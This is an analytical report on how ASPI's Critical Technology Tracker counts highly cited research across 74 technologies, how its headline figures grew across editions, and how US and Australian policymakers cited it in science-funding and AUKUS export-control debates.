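# How Washington, Canberra and Beijing Received ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker

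## What the tracker counts and what it has found

The Critical Technology Tracker is a public dataset that ranks countries and institutions by how much of the world's most-cited research they publish in 74 fields, including electric batteries, hypersonic flight, vaccines and generative AI. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and strategic policy think tank in Canberra, launched it in March 2023. The Australian government founded ASPI in 2001 as a source of new policy ideas, and the institute describes itself as independent and non-partisan. Its funding is a point of dispute with Beijing. The US State Department and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US technology policy group, paid for the first version of the tracker, and the Australian government helped pay for the 2024 update.

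The tracker's most widely quoted figure is the number of technologies in which a country has the research lead. A research lead means only that the country ranks first in the number of highly cited papers. In March 2026, China led in 69 of the 74 technologies.

### From a list of technologies to a ranking

The first 44 technologies came largely from a list that the Australian government published in 2022. ASPI has since added technologies beyond that list, after consulting officials and others in several countries, and its *List of Technologies* (2025) defines all 74. Each counts once, though they vary a good deal in breadth. Machine learning is a core branch of AI, while air-independent propulsion is a way of keeping a submarine under water for weeks.

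Some of the fields overlap, so a country that is strong in one broad area can collect several leads from partly the same papers. The searches for the December 2025 edition returned more than 9 million papers, or 7.7 million after ASPI removed duplicates across technologies, according to The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), an update on ASPI's commentary site. Where ASPI draws the boundaries between fields can also decide which country leads. By its definitions, brain-computer interfaces are usually a subset of neuroprosthetics, yet in that edition China led in the first and the United States in the second.

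For each technology, ASPI writes a search query and runs it on Web of Science, a subscription database of journal articles and conference papers. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first round returned 2.2 million papers from 2018 to 2022, including 526,738 on machine learning and only 871 on space launch systems. About 98.7 percent were in English, so the tracker misses most work in domestic Chinese or Japanese journals. The queries need care because some terms have several meanings. *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024) gives the example of "microsatellite", which is a small spacecraft to an engineer and a stretch of repeating DNA to a geneticist. ASPI keeps its search terms secret to stop anyone gaming later editions, which also prevents outsiders from rerunning the search.

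ASPI then ranks the papers in each technology by number of citations and keeps the top 10 percent. It ranks each publication year separately, because older papers have had more time to be cited, and combines the results for five years. ASPI calls the selected papers high-impact research, and the first edition included about 240,000 of them.

ASPI then gives each paper one point and splits it equally among the authors. If an author lists more than one institution, that author's share is split again. For a paper with five authors, three at Chinese universities, one at an American university and one with a post in each country, China gets 0.7 of the point and the United States gets 0.3. ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) explains that fractions are used because counting every contributor in full would favour papers with dozens of authors. Credit goes to the country where the institution is based, regardless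 of the researcher's nationality.

The tracker adds up each country's points to get its share of a field, but the headline count records only which country came first, not the size of its lead. In March 2023 China had an almost eightfold lead in coatings, while the United States led in space launch systems with 19.67 percent against the runner-up's 18.24 percent. With 95 high-impact papers in that field, the gap was less than one and a half papers. Each counted as one lead. ASPI also calculates the H-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each), and Gaida and colleagues say a race is too close to call when the two measures disagree on first place. The headline count does not mark those cases.

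### Technology monopoly risk

ASPI also rates the concentration of a field's research in the leading country as low, medium or high. The rating depends on the ratio of that country's high-impact research to the second country's, and on how many of the world's top ten institutions in the field are in the leading country.

- **High:** more than three times the nearest competitor's research, and at least eight of the top ten institutions.
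- **Medium:** at least twice the nearest competitor's research, and at least five of the top ten institutions.
- **Low:** everything else.

(ASPI's method page has "at least 3x" for the high rating where its 2026 update has "more than three times". The difference would matter only to a field sitting at exactly three.)

A field moves up a level only if the leading country passes both tests. ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies* (2023), a brief on fields that matter to the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, gives the example of a country with a 2.5-fold lead but only four of the top ten institutions. The lead is big enough for a medium rating, but the country is one institution short, so the field rates low. In a real case from the same brief, China had a 2.33-fold lead in post-quantum cryptography, the design of codes that a quantum computer could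 not break, but only four of the top ten institutions, so that field also rated low. Advanced aircraft engines missed a high rating because the leading country had only seven of the top ten institutions, despite a 4.15-fold lead.

The second test is sensitive to how ASPI counts institutions. In 2023 ASPI treated the ten campuses of the University of California as one institution, and in 2024 it counted them separately. It has kept the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has more than a hundred institutes, as a single entry. Such choices don't affect a country's share of papers, but they can change which institutions are in the top ten and therefore the rating. Treating the European Union as one country can also change the rating, because it can put a stronger competitor in second place.

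### The editions and where the increases came from

| Edition | Papers from | Technologies added | China's headline count | High-risk ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2018–2022 | 44 at launch | 37 of 44 | 8 |
| June 2023 | 2018–2022 | 7 | – | – |
| September 2023 | 2018–2022 | 13 | 53 of 64 (later given as 52) | 14 |
| August 2024 | 2019–2023 | none | 57 of 64 | 24 |
| August 2024, historical data | 2003–2007 | none | 3 of 64 | – |
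| December 2025 | 2020–2024 | 10 | 66 of 74 | 33 |
| March 2026 | 2021–2025 | none | 69 of 74 | 41 |

The number of technologies in which China leads rose from 37 to 69 in three years, mostly because ASPI lengthened the list. It added seven technologies relevant to AUKUS in June 2023 and thirteen more, mainly sensors and biotechnologies, that September (dates and numbers from ASPI's *Our Reports*). The publication window stayed the same for all twenty. China led in many of them, including radar and inertial navigation, but China and the United States each led in two of the four new biotechnologies (The Strategist, *ASPI’s critical tech tracker updates*, 2023). Breaking Defense (2023) reported that China now led in 53 of 64 technologies, while ASPI's 2024 report puts the number at 52 for the same window. Either way, China's share of the list fell slightly, from 84 percent to 83 or 81.

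The number of technologies in which China led rose from 52 to 57 in August 2024, although ASPI had added none to the tracker. China took first place in quantum sensors, high-performance computing, gravitational sensors, space launch, and advanced chip design and fabrication. ASPI had moved its five-year window forward a year, but it had also improved its search terms and cleaned its data, and the published figures do not separate the effects of these changes. The result for quantum sensors calls for caution because ASPI had put China ahead in March 2023 and the United States ahead that September, using the same five years. China regained first place in 2024 with 24.1 percent to the United States' 23.8.

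In December 2025 the number of technologies in which China leads rose by nine. Eight of these were among the ten technologies new to the list, including generative AI and computer vision, and the ninth was small satellites, where China overtook the United States. China still led in 89 percent of the technologies listed, the same share as before. In March 2026 its total rose to 69 with no change to the list. China overtook the United States in natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy, all of which the United States had led narrowly, according to The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2026).

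About 23 of the 32 extra leads since launch came from technologies that ASPI added, and nine from new or revised data. Successive five-year windows share four years, and the newest papers have had little time to gather citations. The 2025 papers in the March 2026 edition had at most fifteen months.

The best evidence that China's rise is not an artefact is the historical comparison of August 2024, which applies one list of 64 technologies to both 2003–2007 and 2019–2023. In the first period the United States led in 60 of them and China in three; in the second, the United States led in seven and China in 57. Wong Leung and colleagues warn that some fields barely existed in the early years, when a single paper could lift a country from 20th place to second. That applies to distributed ledgers (the technology behind Bitcoin) and adversarial AI, each of which had a year with just one high-impact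 paper, but hardly to radar or batteries. The monopoly ratings are further evidence, since China gained eight high ratings between December 2025 and March 2026 with no change to the list. One was for machine learning, which had been rated low in 2023 and medium in 2024.

### Research as a leading indicator

ASPI presents the ranking as a guide to countries' likely future capability, not a measure of who has the best technology now. The March 2026 update in The Strategist says it shows the intensity of a country's research effort, and hence its likely future level. Wong Leung and colleagues likewise write that the tracker is meant to improve understanding of "strategic intent and potential future S&T [science and technology] capability".

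The argument that papers can predict future technology rests on patents. Gaida and colleagues cite findings that patents refer to 80 percent of the papers in the top 0.01 percent by citations, 60 percent of those in the top 0.1 percent and 40 percent of those in the top 1 percent, but to almost none in the bottom half. Patents that cite research directly are also worth 26 percent more than comparable ones that do not. These findings are decent evidence that heavily cited science feeds invention, but they include no figure for the top 10 percent, which the tracker uses and where the link is presumably weaker. ASPI chose this wider band because some fields are so small that the top 1 percent would contain only a handful of papers. It also considered patents and venture capital as measures, but judged the international data too unreliable.

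China's test of a nuclear-capable hypersonic missile in 2021 reportedly surprised US intelligence. Gaida and colleagues argue that a tool like the tracker would have made it less surprising, since China was producing 48 percent of high-impact research on advanced aircraft engines, a category that includes hypersonics. But their data run to the end of 2022, so some of those papers came out after the test.

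Batteries are a better example. China's research output climbed from the early 2000s, the government backed electric vehicles with subsidies and tax breaks, and by 2022 China made 77 percent of the world's electric batteries. But ASPI's own reports also contain cases where research rank and industrial strength don't match. China has had reliability problems with jet engines, yet it had all of the top ten research institutions in that field by 2024, a lead that Wong Leung and colleagues interpret as an effort to catch up. Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips but ranked only seventh for research on them, down from third in 2003–2007. The ranking alone therefore doesn't show whether a country that leads in research is ahead in the technology itself or behind and spending heavily.

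The tracker misses research that firms and governments do not publish. Huawei, a major maker of mobile network equipment, ranked only 58th among institutions in advanced radiofrequency communication, the field that includes 5G. Wong Leung and colleagues also suspect that some American defence research moved into classified programmes after its public output peaked, which would make the US decline look steeper than it was.

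### Zhang's objections and ASPI's answer

In April 2023 the Australia-China Relations Institute (ACRI) at the University of Technology Sydney published an early critique by Marina Zhang, an associate professor at the institute, titled *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality*. On the counting method, Zhang argues that citations are a poor measure of quality, that they favour large organisations when self-citations count, and that ASPI gives too little weight to the influence of journals and authors. Zhang also says that other ways of analysing citations, such as looking at which papers are cited together, put the United States well ahead in many fields.

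ASPI had addressed self-citation before Zhang wrote. Gaida and colleagues call it a known limitation but add that it "can be legitimate", as when researchers build on their own earlier results. They also concede that researchers tend to cite colleagues from their own country, which raises the figures of countries that publish a lot. In 2024 Wong Leung and colleagues returned to the issue, calling it "clubbing", and said it was one reason they chose Web of Science, which has editorial checks, and left out the Chinese Science Citation Database. This only partly addresses the problem, because citations between Chinese authors in journals that Web of Science covers still count in full, and the published method describes no step to discount them.

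These objections do affect the ranking, but how much depends on the size of the lead. Of China's 57 leads in August 2024, 14 were less than twofold, and some of those were so small that a modest correction for home-country citation might reverse them. The other 43 were twofold or more. To erase a twofold lead, at least a quarter of China's high-impact papers in the field would have to drop out of the count and all be replaced by papers from the runner-up. Home-country citation could in principle have an effect that large, but Zhang doesn't estimate it, and it is very hard to believe that it could account for a sixfold or tenfold lead. Size is also a real advantage, and Wong Leung and colleagues say the Chinese Academy of Sciences owes its dominance to it. It would distort a ranking of average paper quality, but ASPI is trying to rank national output, and size is part of that.

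Zhang's broader complaint is that ASPI infers technological dominance from research output. By Zhang's figures, industry uses less than 4 percent of Chinese universities' research output, and Chinese firms still depend on foreign suppliers at many points. All of that could be true without changing the ranking. ASPI accepts the distinction when it writes about jet engines but overlooks it in the March 2026 update, which concludes that in 41 technologies other countries can no longer compete and should be working out how to avoid becoming dependent. ASPI can support such a claim for batteries with production figures, but for most of the other 40 technologies it would need similar evidence of who makes the product in each field and who could stop supplying it.

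## How the count was used in Congress and in talk of a technology race

In Washington, people who cited the tracker usually quoted only the headline count, and several didn't mention that it measures research. They used it to argue for export controls, larger science budgets and moving money out of basic science.

### The count in testimony and letters

Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, testified to the House Select Committee on China on July 26, 2023. In an opening statement titled *Ensuring US Leadership in the Critical and Emerging Technologies*, Gorman said China held "global leads" in 37 of the 44 technologies ASPI tracked, but warned that there was "no definitive accounting". The warning was sensible, but it gave members no indication that the leads were in research. Gorman made more than a dozen recommendations, including new export controls, screening of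 American investment abroad and a government centre to keep measuring the competition with China.

The proposal for a centre follows most directly from the warning. In *Commanding Heights* (2023), the transcript of a hearing by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Gorman gives the example of LiDAR, the laser sensors that help self-driving vehicles navigate. Around 2018, American firms nearly dominated the market, and a Chinese newspaper listed LiDAR as a technology for which China depended on foreign suppliers. By 2023 Chinese companies were developing their own, and Gorman warned that controls on a product China can already get elsewhere might only leave a gap in the market for Chinese firms to fill. To time such controls, officials need to know who makes a product and who depends on it, which the tracker doesn't measure.

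In February 2025, the House Science Committee used the count in *The State of U.S. Science and Technology* (2025), a background paper for a hearing. The committee wrote that China had a "global lead" in 37 of the 44 technologies that ASPI "is now tracking". By then ASPI was tracking 64 and had China ahead in 57, according to the August 2024 report that the committee cited in its footnote. The committee included the count in a passage on China's research spending and industrial plans and did not tie it to a proposal.

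Later that month, a group of former national security officials, including former defense secretary Chuck Hagel and Chris Miller, acting defense secretary in President Trump's first term, wrote to Trump and the leaders of both houses of Congress. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most kinds of non-medical research, had just dismissed 170 employees. According to Reuters, the signatories wanted Congress to give the NSF at least $16 billion that fiscal year. They cited ASPI's historical comparison, in which China goes from first in three of 64 technologies to first in 57, and added, "This is a race that we cannot afford to lose."

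Reuters's summary also leaves out the word "research", but that matters less here because the signatories were asking for research money. ASPI made the same case that week in The Strategist's *US cuts to science and technology could fast-track China’s tech dominance* (2025), noting that the NSF funds 80 percent of fundamental computing research at US institutions. China was already ahead in papers from 2019 to 2023, so cuts made in 2025 can't explain its lead. ASPI argues that they could widen it, which is plausible, but doesn't estimate by how much. The signatories also singled out the NSF directorate that helps turn discoveries into products, and a count of papers can't show whether that directorate succeeds.

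The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used ASPI's count, which put China first in 57 of 64 technologies, to argue for larger federal research budgets and a doubled tax credit for private research. ITIF's *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies* states clearly that ASPI counted publications, but it misreads the monopoly ratings. Its table of technologies that China might monopolise includes quantum computing, which the same article lists among the fields where the United States leads. ASPI's ratings measure how concentrated research is in the leading country, so the medium rating for quantum computing refers to American research.

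The figure of 57 was still in use on July 21, 2026, when Walter Copan testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on how to measure scientific competition. Copan is a former director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *Measuring What Matters*, Copan (2026) told senators that China "is currently seen as leading in 57 of 64 technology categories" and that the United States "still holds the clear lead in the remaining seven". ASPI had published two newer editions by then, and the latest showed China ahead in 69 of 74 categories. China had also overtaken the United States in four of the seven categories where Copan said the United States led.

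Using the old figure didn't help Copan's case, because it understated China's position. A more serious problem is that Copan never says the 57 leads are in research, then lists highly cited publications as a further area where China is ahead. A senator could easily have taken the 57 leads for a broader finding about technology and the publications for separate evidence. Copan used the comparison to argue for a national science and technology strategy, stronger patent rights and more American involvement in setting technical standards, and against a proposed White House rule on research grants.

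Another witness at the same hearing, ITIF founder Robert Atkinson, drew a very different conclusion from ASPI's work. Atkinson (2026), in *Testimony to the US Senate Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*, quoted ASPI's newest finding, that China is moving towards a monopolistic position in most fields of research, as one of twelve measures of scientific output. He wanted the government to abandon its post-war model of letting scientists choose their own basic research and to put more of the money into applied work for strategically important industries, because, he argued, most of the benefit of basic research spills over to other countries. The tracker can't settle this disagreement because it counts basic and applied papers alike.

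### Members of Congress and their own measures

Apart from the Science Committee's background paper, these uses all come from witnesses, former officials and think tanks. Outside the debate on AUKUS, members of Congress seem to have relied mostly on other evidence. At the 2023 hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the select committee's senior Democrat, cited a Chinese university's estimate that nearly 60 percent of the world's top AI researchers were in the United States and 12 percent in China. He also showed that American companies led in 25 of the 35 technologies on the Chinese newspaper's list of weak points.

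In February 2025 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, held a hearing subtitled "Who is winning?". Its co-chairs opened with China's progress against Made in China 2025, a ten-year industrial plan, and did not mention ASPI in their statements (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Hearing on Made in China 2025*, 2025). One witness, Lin, came from the Special Competitive Studies Project, which had helped pay for the first version of the tracker. Lin instead presented the group's own assessment of twelve technologies (*Made in China 2025*, 2025). It put China ahead in only four: advanced batteries, 5G, commercial drones and advanced manufacturing. It classed AI as hotly contested.

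The commission's staff later judged China by its market share, its use of domestic suppliers and its ability to make particular products in *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025). They found that China had broadly met its goals in about half of the sectors. This result is far less lopsided than the tracker's count of 57 of 64, though China's goals were ambitious and it made large gains even where it missed them.

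Members could also defend research funding without accepting that China was ahead. Six days before Copan testified, Ro Khanna, by then the select committee's senior Democrat, argued that China wants American research because it is the best in the world. "America leads," Khanna said in the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Transcript of Ranking Member Khanna’s Opening Statement* (2026). Khanna feared that budget cuts and hostility to foreign scientists would throw that lead away, and cited a 15 percent fall in admissions to PhD programmes as evidence.

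The choice of policy evidently didn't depend on which country led in papers. Hagel and the other signatories wanted more money for science because they thought China was ahead, while Khanna wanted it because he thought America was. The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, agreed with Khanna that America was ahead but emphasised a different remedy. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) calls for a government-wide ban on using federal research money for work with blacklisted Chinese institutions.

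Khanna's premise conflicts with the headline count, but some evidence supports it. According to figures in Atkinson's testimony, the United States had 37 percent of the world's highly cited researchers in 2025 and China had 20 percent, although the shares had been 53 and 4 percent in 2014. ASPI's own data on where authors work, which The Strategist introduced in December 2025, also rank the United States first as an employer of the people who wrote the top 1 percent and top 10 percent of papers. ASPI takes these data from researchers' profiles in an international register, so the result depends on which researchers keep a profile.

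### The language of a race

Congress was talking about a technology race before ASPI launched the tracker. In February 2023 Frank Lucas, then chair of the House Science Committee, warned that letting China win the "tech race" would endanger national security and Americans' privacy (The Washington Times, 2023). Sixteen senators from both parties later proposed in *Senate Resolution 716* (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the United States should "dominate" AI and other foundational technologies, but they did not use the tracker's count.

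ASPI also described the competition as a race. It began its February 2025 article by asking whether the United States was trying to lose "the technology race with China", and in December 2025 it promised readers the most current picture of "the tech race for strategic advantage". In the December article, it also explained that the tracker doesn't measure a country's overall strength in a technology. Some journalists did not make this clear. Asia Times reported that China "leads the world in nearly 90%" of critical technologies, while Information Age's headline about the previous edition, *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*, specified research.

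Not every China hawk accepts the comparison with a race. *Innovation in the Crosshairs* (2025), Senate committee testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing, argues that China is winning "because it isn't racing" and is playing a different game. This is a fair objection to put to ASPI, because a rolling count of papers has no end point at which the leading country wins.

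### Research and the AI race

AI is a useful test of what a research lead is worth, because outsiders can compare the models companies release. In December 2025 ASPI rated generative AI and computer vision high for technology monopoly risk. In March 2026 The Strategist reported that machine learning and advanced data analytics had received the same rating. China also passed the United States in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language and the field closest to chatbots.

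As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, but they are some months behind. This doesn't refute ASPI, which offers the ranking as a guide to the future. Nine months is also too short to judge what first place in natural language processing will lead to. But China already led in machine learning research in the August 2024 edition, and more than two years later the best models are still American. ASPI's last two updates give no date by which a research lead should become a technological one, so it is hard to know what would count against the prediction.

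China's lead in AI research also depends on how selective the measure is. Atkinson's testimony includes three figures from Stanford University's AI Index:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of all AI citations, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Highly cited AI publications in the top 100 journals | 41 | 46 |

China's figure falls from 2.4 times the American one to 1.6 times, and the United States is slightly ahead on the narrowest measure. ITIF reports that China has 30 percent of the top 10 percent of AI papers and the United States has 18 percent, a ratio of about 1.7. If a small number of papers drive most progress in AI, the tracker's wide band exaggerates China's position in this field.

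Computing power is a larger obstacle for China, because AI depends on advanced chips. ASPI has ranked China first in research on the design and fabrication of these chips since August 2024. Yet in November 2025 Blaugher and colleagues reported that many industry analysts put China at least two years behind the leading edge in production. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made an advanced chip for Huawei by pushing older machines to their limits, but this was significantly less efficient, and the commission's staff doubted that the process could meet all of China's demand. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers met only 9.6 percent of domestic demand for equipment to make chips in the 14-to-20-nanometre range, and these chips are well short of the most advanced. Blaugher and colleagues attribute the lag to the head start of established firms and, probably, to export controls by the United States and its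 partners. Chinese firms have done much better in older chips, where their share of world production capacity rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023.

Politicians who discuss the AI race often start with chips. In June 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called them the "keystone" of the American position, according to an article posted by Senator Banks's office (2026). Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, has said that China is ahead in talent and energy supply but that the United States still leads in advanced AI chips, according to his office's *Senator Coons pushes for more investments in U.S. AI leadership*. A focus on chips leads more naturally to export controls than to science budgets, and Mast has introduced a bill to increase congressional oversight of AI chip exports.

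### The CSIS assessment and ASPI's warning

CSIS reached a more favourable verdict on the United States with a method called Tech Edge, which Featherston (2026), in *Tech Edge*, presents as a playbook for long-term competition. The method starts from the conditions that a country needs to develop and produce a technology. It sorts technologies into four types, by how widely people can apply them and how hard they are to produce. Copan's testimony summarises the types and the results:

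| Type | Examples | What a country needs | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | AI, advanced chips, biotechnology | Deep capital markets, research networks, companies that can coordinate platforms | United States |
| Precision | Jet engines, chipmaking lithography | Trusted partners, rigorous certification | United States |
| Production | High-end machine tools, robotics | Long-term capital, continuing workforce training | China increasingly competitive |
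| Base | Batteries, rare earths, steel and aluminium alloys | Coordinated supply chains, processing plants | China dominant |

ASPI and CSIS disagree most sharply about jet engines and machine tools. ASPI rates China's research concentration in advanced aircraft engines as high, and by ITIF's figures China's share of top papers on high-specification machining is 56 percentage points above the American share. But according to the summary in Manufacturing USA's *Tech Edge*, China still can't produce a certified jet engine or compete in high-end machine tools. Certification and precision manufacturing take years of practice with real products, which a firm can't get by publishing papers.

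The two results are also compatible in AI because anyone can read a published paper. Atkinson complains that Chinese researchers benefit from American basic science by reading the journals and attending the conferences, and American companies can use Chinese papers in the same way without sharing their own chips, data centres or capital. A country can therefore publish less and still build the best models, provided it has people who understand the research and the computing power to apply it. Tech Edge takes those conditions into account, but its broad judgement of a whole group of technologies is harder to check than a count. Copan cites both results in the same testimony, and senators could have seen more easily why they differ if Copan had told them that the first was about research.

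ASPI accepts part of this explanation. In its February 2025 article, it described the main remaining American advantage as "downstream in implementing technology" and warned that even this advantage was at risk as China's investment in science paid off. The description fits AI but not technology in general. The four fields where Lin put China ahead all depend on manufacturing or infrastructure, and Lin worried that Americans would invent fusion energy and then struggle to build commercial reactors.

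The warning about AI is more persuasive. Lin pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab whose R1 model showed in January 2025 that a relatively small team could get strong results with less computing power. If China also learns to make enough advanced chips, its labs will have many researchers to draw on, and the research lead that ASPI measures could matter much more.

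## The tracker in AUKUS Pillar II debate and Australian policy

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the AUKUS security partnership in September 2021. Pillar I is a plan to equip Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers joint work on other military technologies, including AI, quantum computing, undersea drones, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare (jamming an enemy's radar and radio while protecting one's own).

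Pillar II can work only if companies and laboratories in the three countries can exchange designs and equipment. In 2023 the main legal obstacle was the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules that control exports of defence technology. Canada was exempt from many of ITAR's licence requirements, and Australia and the UK wanted a similar exemption.

### China's lead in 19 of 23 technologies

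In its AUKUS brief of June 2023, ASPI ranked countries by high-impact research in 23 technologies it considered important to Pillar II. China ranked first in 19 of them and the United States in the other four: quantum computing, quantum sensors, natural language processing, and advanced chip design and fabrication.

ASPI chose the 23 technologies itself. The Strategist's *AUKUS* (2023), ASPI's article about the brief, points out that the three governments had given little detail about what Pillar II would include. The Japan Times nevertheless described the 23 technologies as "set as priorities by the AUKUS defense partnership". ASPI's choice affects the number in which China led, since seven of the 23 are undersea technologies and China led in all seven.

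The gap is large in autonomous underwater vehicles, where China had 56.9 percent of the high-impact papers and the United States, in second place, had 9.5 percent. With the UK and Australia included, the AUKUS partners had 14.3 percent, so China's share was still about four times theirs. All of the top ten institutions were Chinese, led by Harbin Engineering University.

More partners wouldn't change the result in this field, because all other countries combined had only 43.1 percent. ASPI says that in a number of areas no combination of countries can exceed China's share. Its figures strictly support this in only three: underwater vehicles, coatings, and the detection and tracking of hypersonic weapons. In sonar, China had 49.6 percent, so all the others combined would have slightly more, though no real alliance would include them all.

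The brief also overstates some of China's leads. It says that in fields where at least nine of the top ten institutions are Chinese, they produce eight times as much high-impact research as the second-ranked country. But the eightfold lead is in coatings, where eight of the top ten are Chinese. In the four fields with nine or ten, China's lead ranges from about threefold to sixfold.

Combining the partners' shares does change first place in some fields, as ASPI's figures show:

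| Technology | China | United States | Three partners combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic detection and tracking | 73.3% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Autonomous underwater vehicles | 56.9% | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Electronic warfare | 46.5% | 14.3% | 19.9% |
| Machine learning | 33.2% | 17.9% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial AI | 30.9% | 25.1% | 33.7% |
| Advanced robotics | 27.9% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| Autonomous systems operation | 26.2% | 21.0% | 29.6% |
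| Protective cybersecurity | 22.3% | 16.8% | 27.8% |

The partners overtake China in the last four rows. The United States already led four other technologies, so the partners are first in eight of the 23 and China is first in 15. In each of the four where the partners overtake China, the United States alone was less than six percentage points behind. In the other 15, it was at least 14.8 points behind, and the UK and Australia never added more than 11 points.

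Australia's contribution is largest in cybersecurity and in adversarial AI, the study of how to attack or deceive AI systems. The University of New South Wales was the world's leading institution in protective cybersecurity, and Australia ranked third in adversarial AI.

### From shares of papers to sharing technology

ASPI argues that China's concentration of expertise could produce a sudden military advance or a monopoly. It concludes that the AUKUS partners should quickly deepen their collaboration and secure supply chains they can trust. It also suggests working with other countries, such as Canada, Japan and India. In quantum communications, where the partners were 5.1 points behind China, adding one more country with a strong research base could put the group ahead.

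This argument lacks a step. The partners' combined share counts papers their researchers have already made public, and it would be the same if the three governments exchanged no designs. ITAR instead restricts defence equipment and the technical data needed to build and use it. Showing that an exemption would help requires evidence that one partner has something another needs and that ITAR prevents them from sharing it.

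Mark Green, a Republican congressman, gave an example of this kind at a hearing in May 2023. The hearing's transcript, *Modernizing U.S. Arms Exports and a Stronger AUKUS* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024), records Green saying that a British defence minister had told him about a UK company with technology that could improve American hypersonic missiles. The company had decided not to sell it to the United States because it would then have come under American control, which could have lost the company sales elsewhere.

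The combined shares would have been a poor guide to this case. In advanced aircraft engines and hypersonics, the partners had 17.2 percent of high-impact papers and China had 48.5 percent, so combining the partners' shares does not change the ranking. One company's technology could still be very valuable to an American missile programme. The partners do rank first in protective cybersecurity when their shares are combined, but ASPI's brief gives no example of a project that export rules had blocked.

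Removing a legal barrier also doesn't put a technology into service. At the same hearing, Representative William Keating asked about the "valley of death" between a prototype and a finished product. Mara Karlin, an assistant secretary of defense, said that governments must decide whether to produce a technology in useful numbers, and that smaller firms often have little experience working with the Pentagon. Keating added that many delays come from technical, production and financial problems as well as red tape.

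ASPI accepts much of this. Its brief says that turning research into major technological gains also takes investment, manufacturing and suitable regulation. The Strategist adds that China, despite its large research lead, relied almost entirely on American and Swedish companies for the precision steel in the bearings of high-performance aircraft engines. It also says that some AUKUS research will never appear in public records. Both points suggest that the partners' position was better than the paper counts imply, although China presumably keeps some of its military research secret too.

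The Strategist also says that most of what could speed up Pillar II is civilian and belongs to universities or companies such as Google. That is a good reason to include them in Pillar II, but it weakens the connection with ITAR, which governs defence exports. An exemption would probably help a missile maker more than it would help a university laboratory that publishes its machine-learning research.

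Some of ASPI's data could even support tighter controls. Of the researchers in China who wrote high-impact papers in the 23 technologies, 14.2 percent had done postgraduate training in an AUKUS country. In hypersonic detection, the share was 19.5 percent. ASPI calls this a "knowledge import". A reader worried about China acquiring Western expertise could see it as a reason to be cautious about sharing more widely.

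### The debate on ITAR exemptions

Members of Congress were already working on Pillar II when ASPI launched the tracker. On March 22, 2023, the House debated a bill requiring the State Department to report on its progress, including how long it took to review export licences for Australia and the UK. Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, spoke of keeping the partners' "technological and military superiority" over China. None of the speakers mentioned ASPI or its tracker (Congressional Record, *Implementation of the Advanced Capabilities Pillar of the Trilateral Security Partnership*, 2023). The bill passed by 393 votes to 4 (Congressional Record, roll call, 2023).

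At the May hearing, McCaul began with Taiwan's wait for weapons it had bought and the burden of American licensing. He said one AUKUS partner spent 1 percent of its annual defence budget on dealing with US export controls. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, pointed to China's military build-up and its advances in bombers, cruise missiles and hypersonics.

Nobody cited the tracker in the spoken session, even when the discussion turned to relevant technologies. Representative Kathy Manning asked how important it was to have the upper hand in cyber, quantum technology and AI. Karlin called it "incredibly important" and talked about the changing security environment, but gave no figures on who was ahead.

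The June brief is also unlikely to have started the reform. At the hearing, Jessica Lewis, an assistant secretary of state, announced that the Biden administration would seek legislation to approve many transfers to Australia and the UK in advance. ASPI published its brief 13 days later. Officials could have known of the tracker, which was already public, but they had more direct reasons to act.

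Several of those reasons were older than the tracker. Defence trade treaties with the two countries, which came into force in 2012 and 2013, exempted some transfers between approved users from licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* warns that the treaties might not cover everything the partners planned. Successive Australian governments had also pressed for changes, and former American ambassadors to Australia had called ITAR "the most significant obstacle" to modernising the alliance, according to the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney.

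In July 2023, House Republicans were proposing a blanket exemption from export controls, while a Senate bill would have lifted only certain licensing requirements (Defense News, *House advances AUKUS authorizations amid sub export control debate*, 2023). McCaul argued that the partners had to "move at a faster pace" to counter China. Meeks replied that Australia and the UK could seek exemptions under existing law, and that a blanket exemption could expose sensitive technology to theft, especially by China (Radio Free Asia, *Democrats question proposed part of AUKUS deal*).

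McCaul and Meeks both regarded China as a serious competitor but disagreed about whether Australian and British safeguards were good enough. ASPI's count of research papers could not have settled that disagreement, because it doesn't measure safeguards. A large Chinese lead could be a reason either to share technology faster or to protect what remained.

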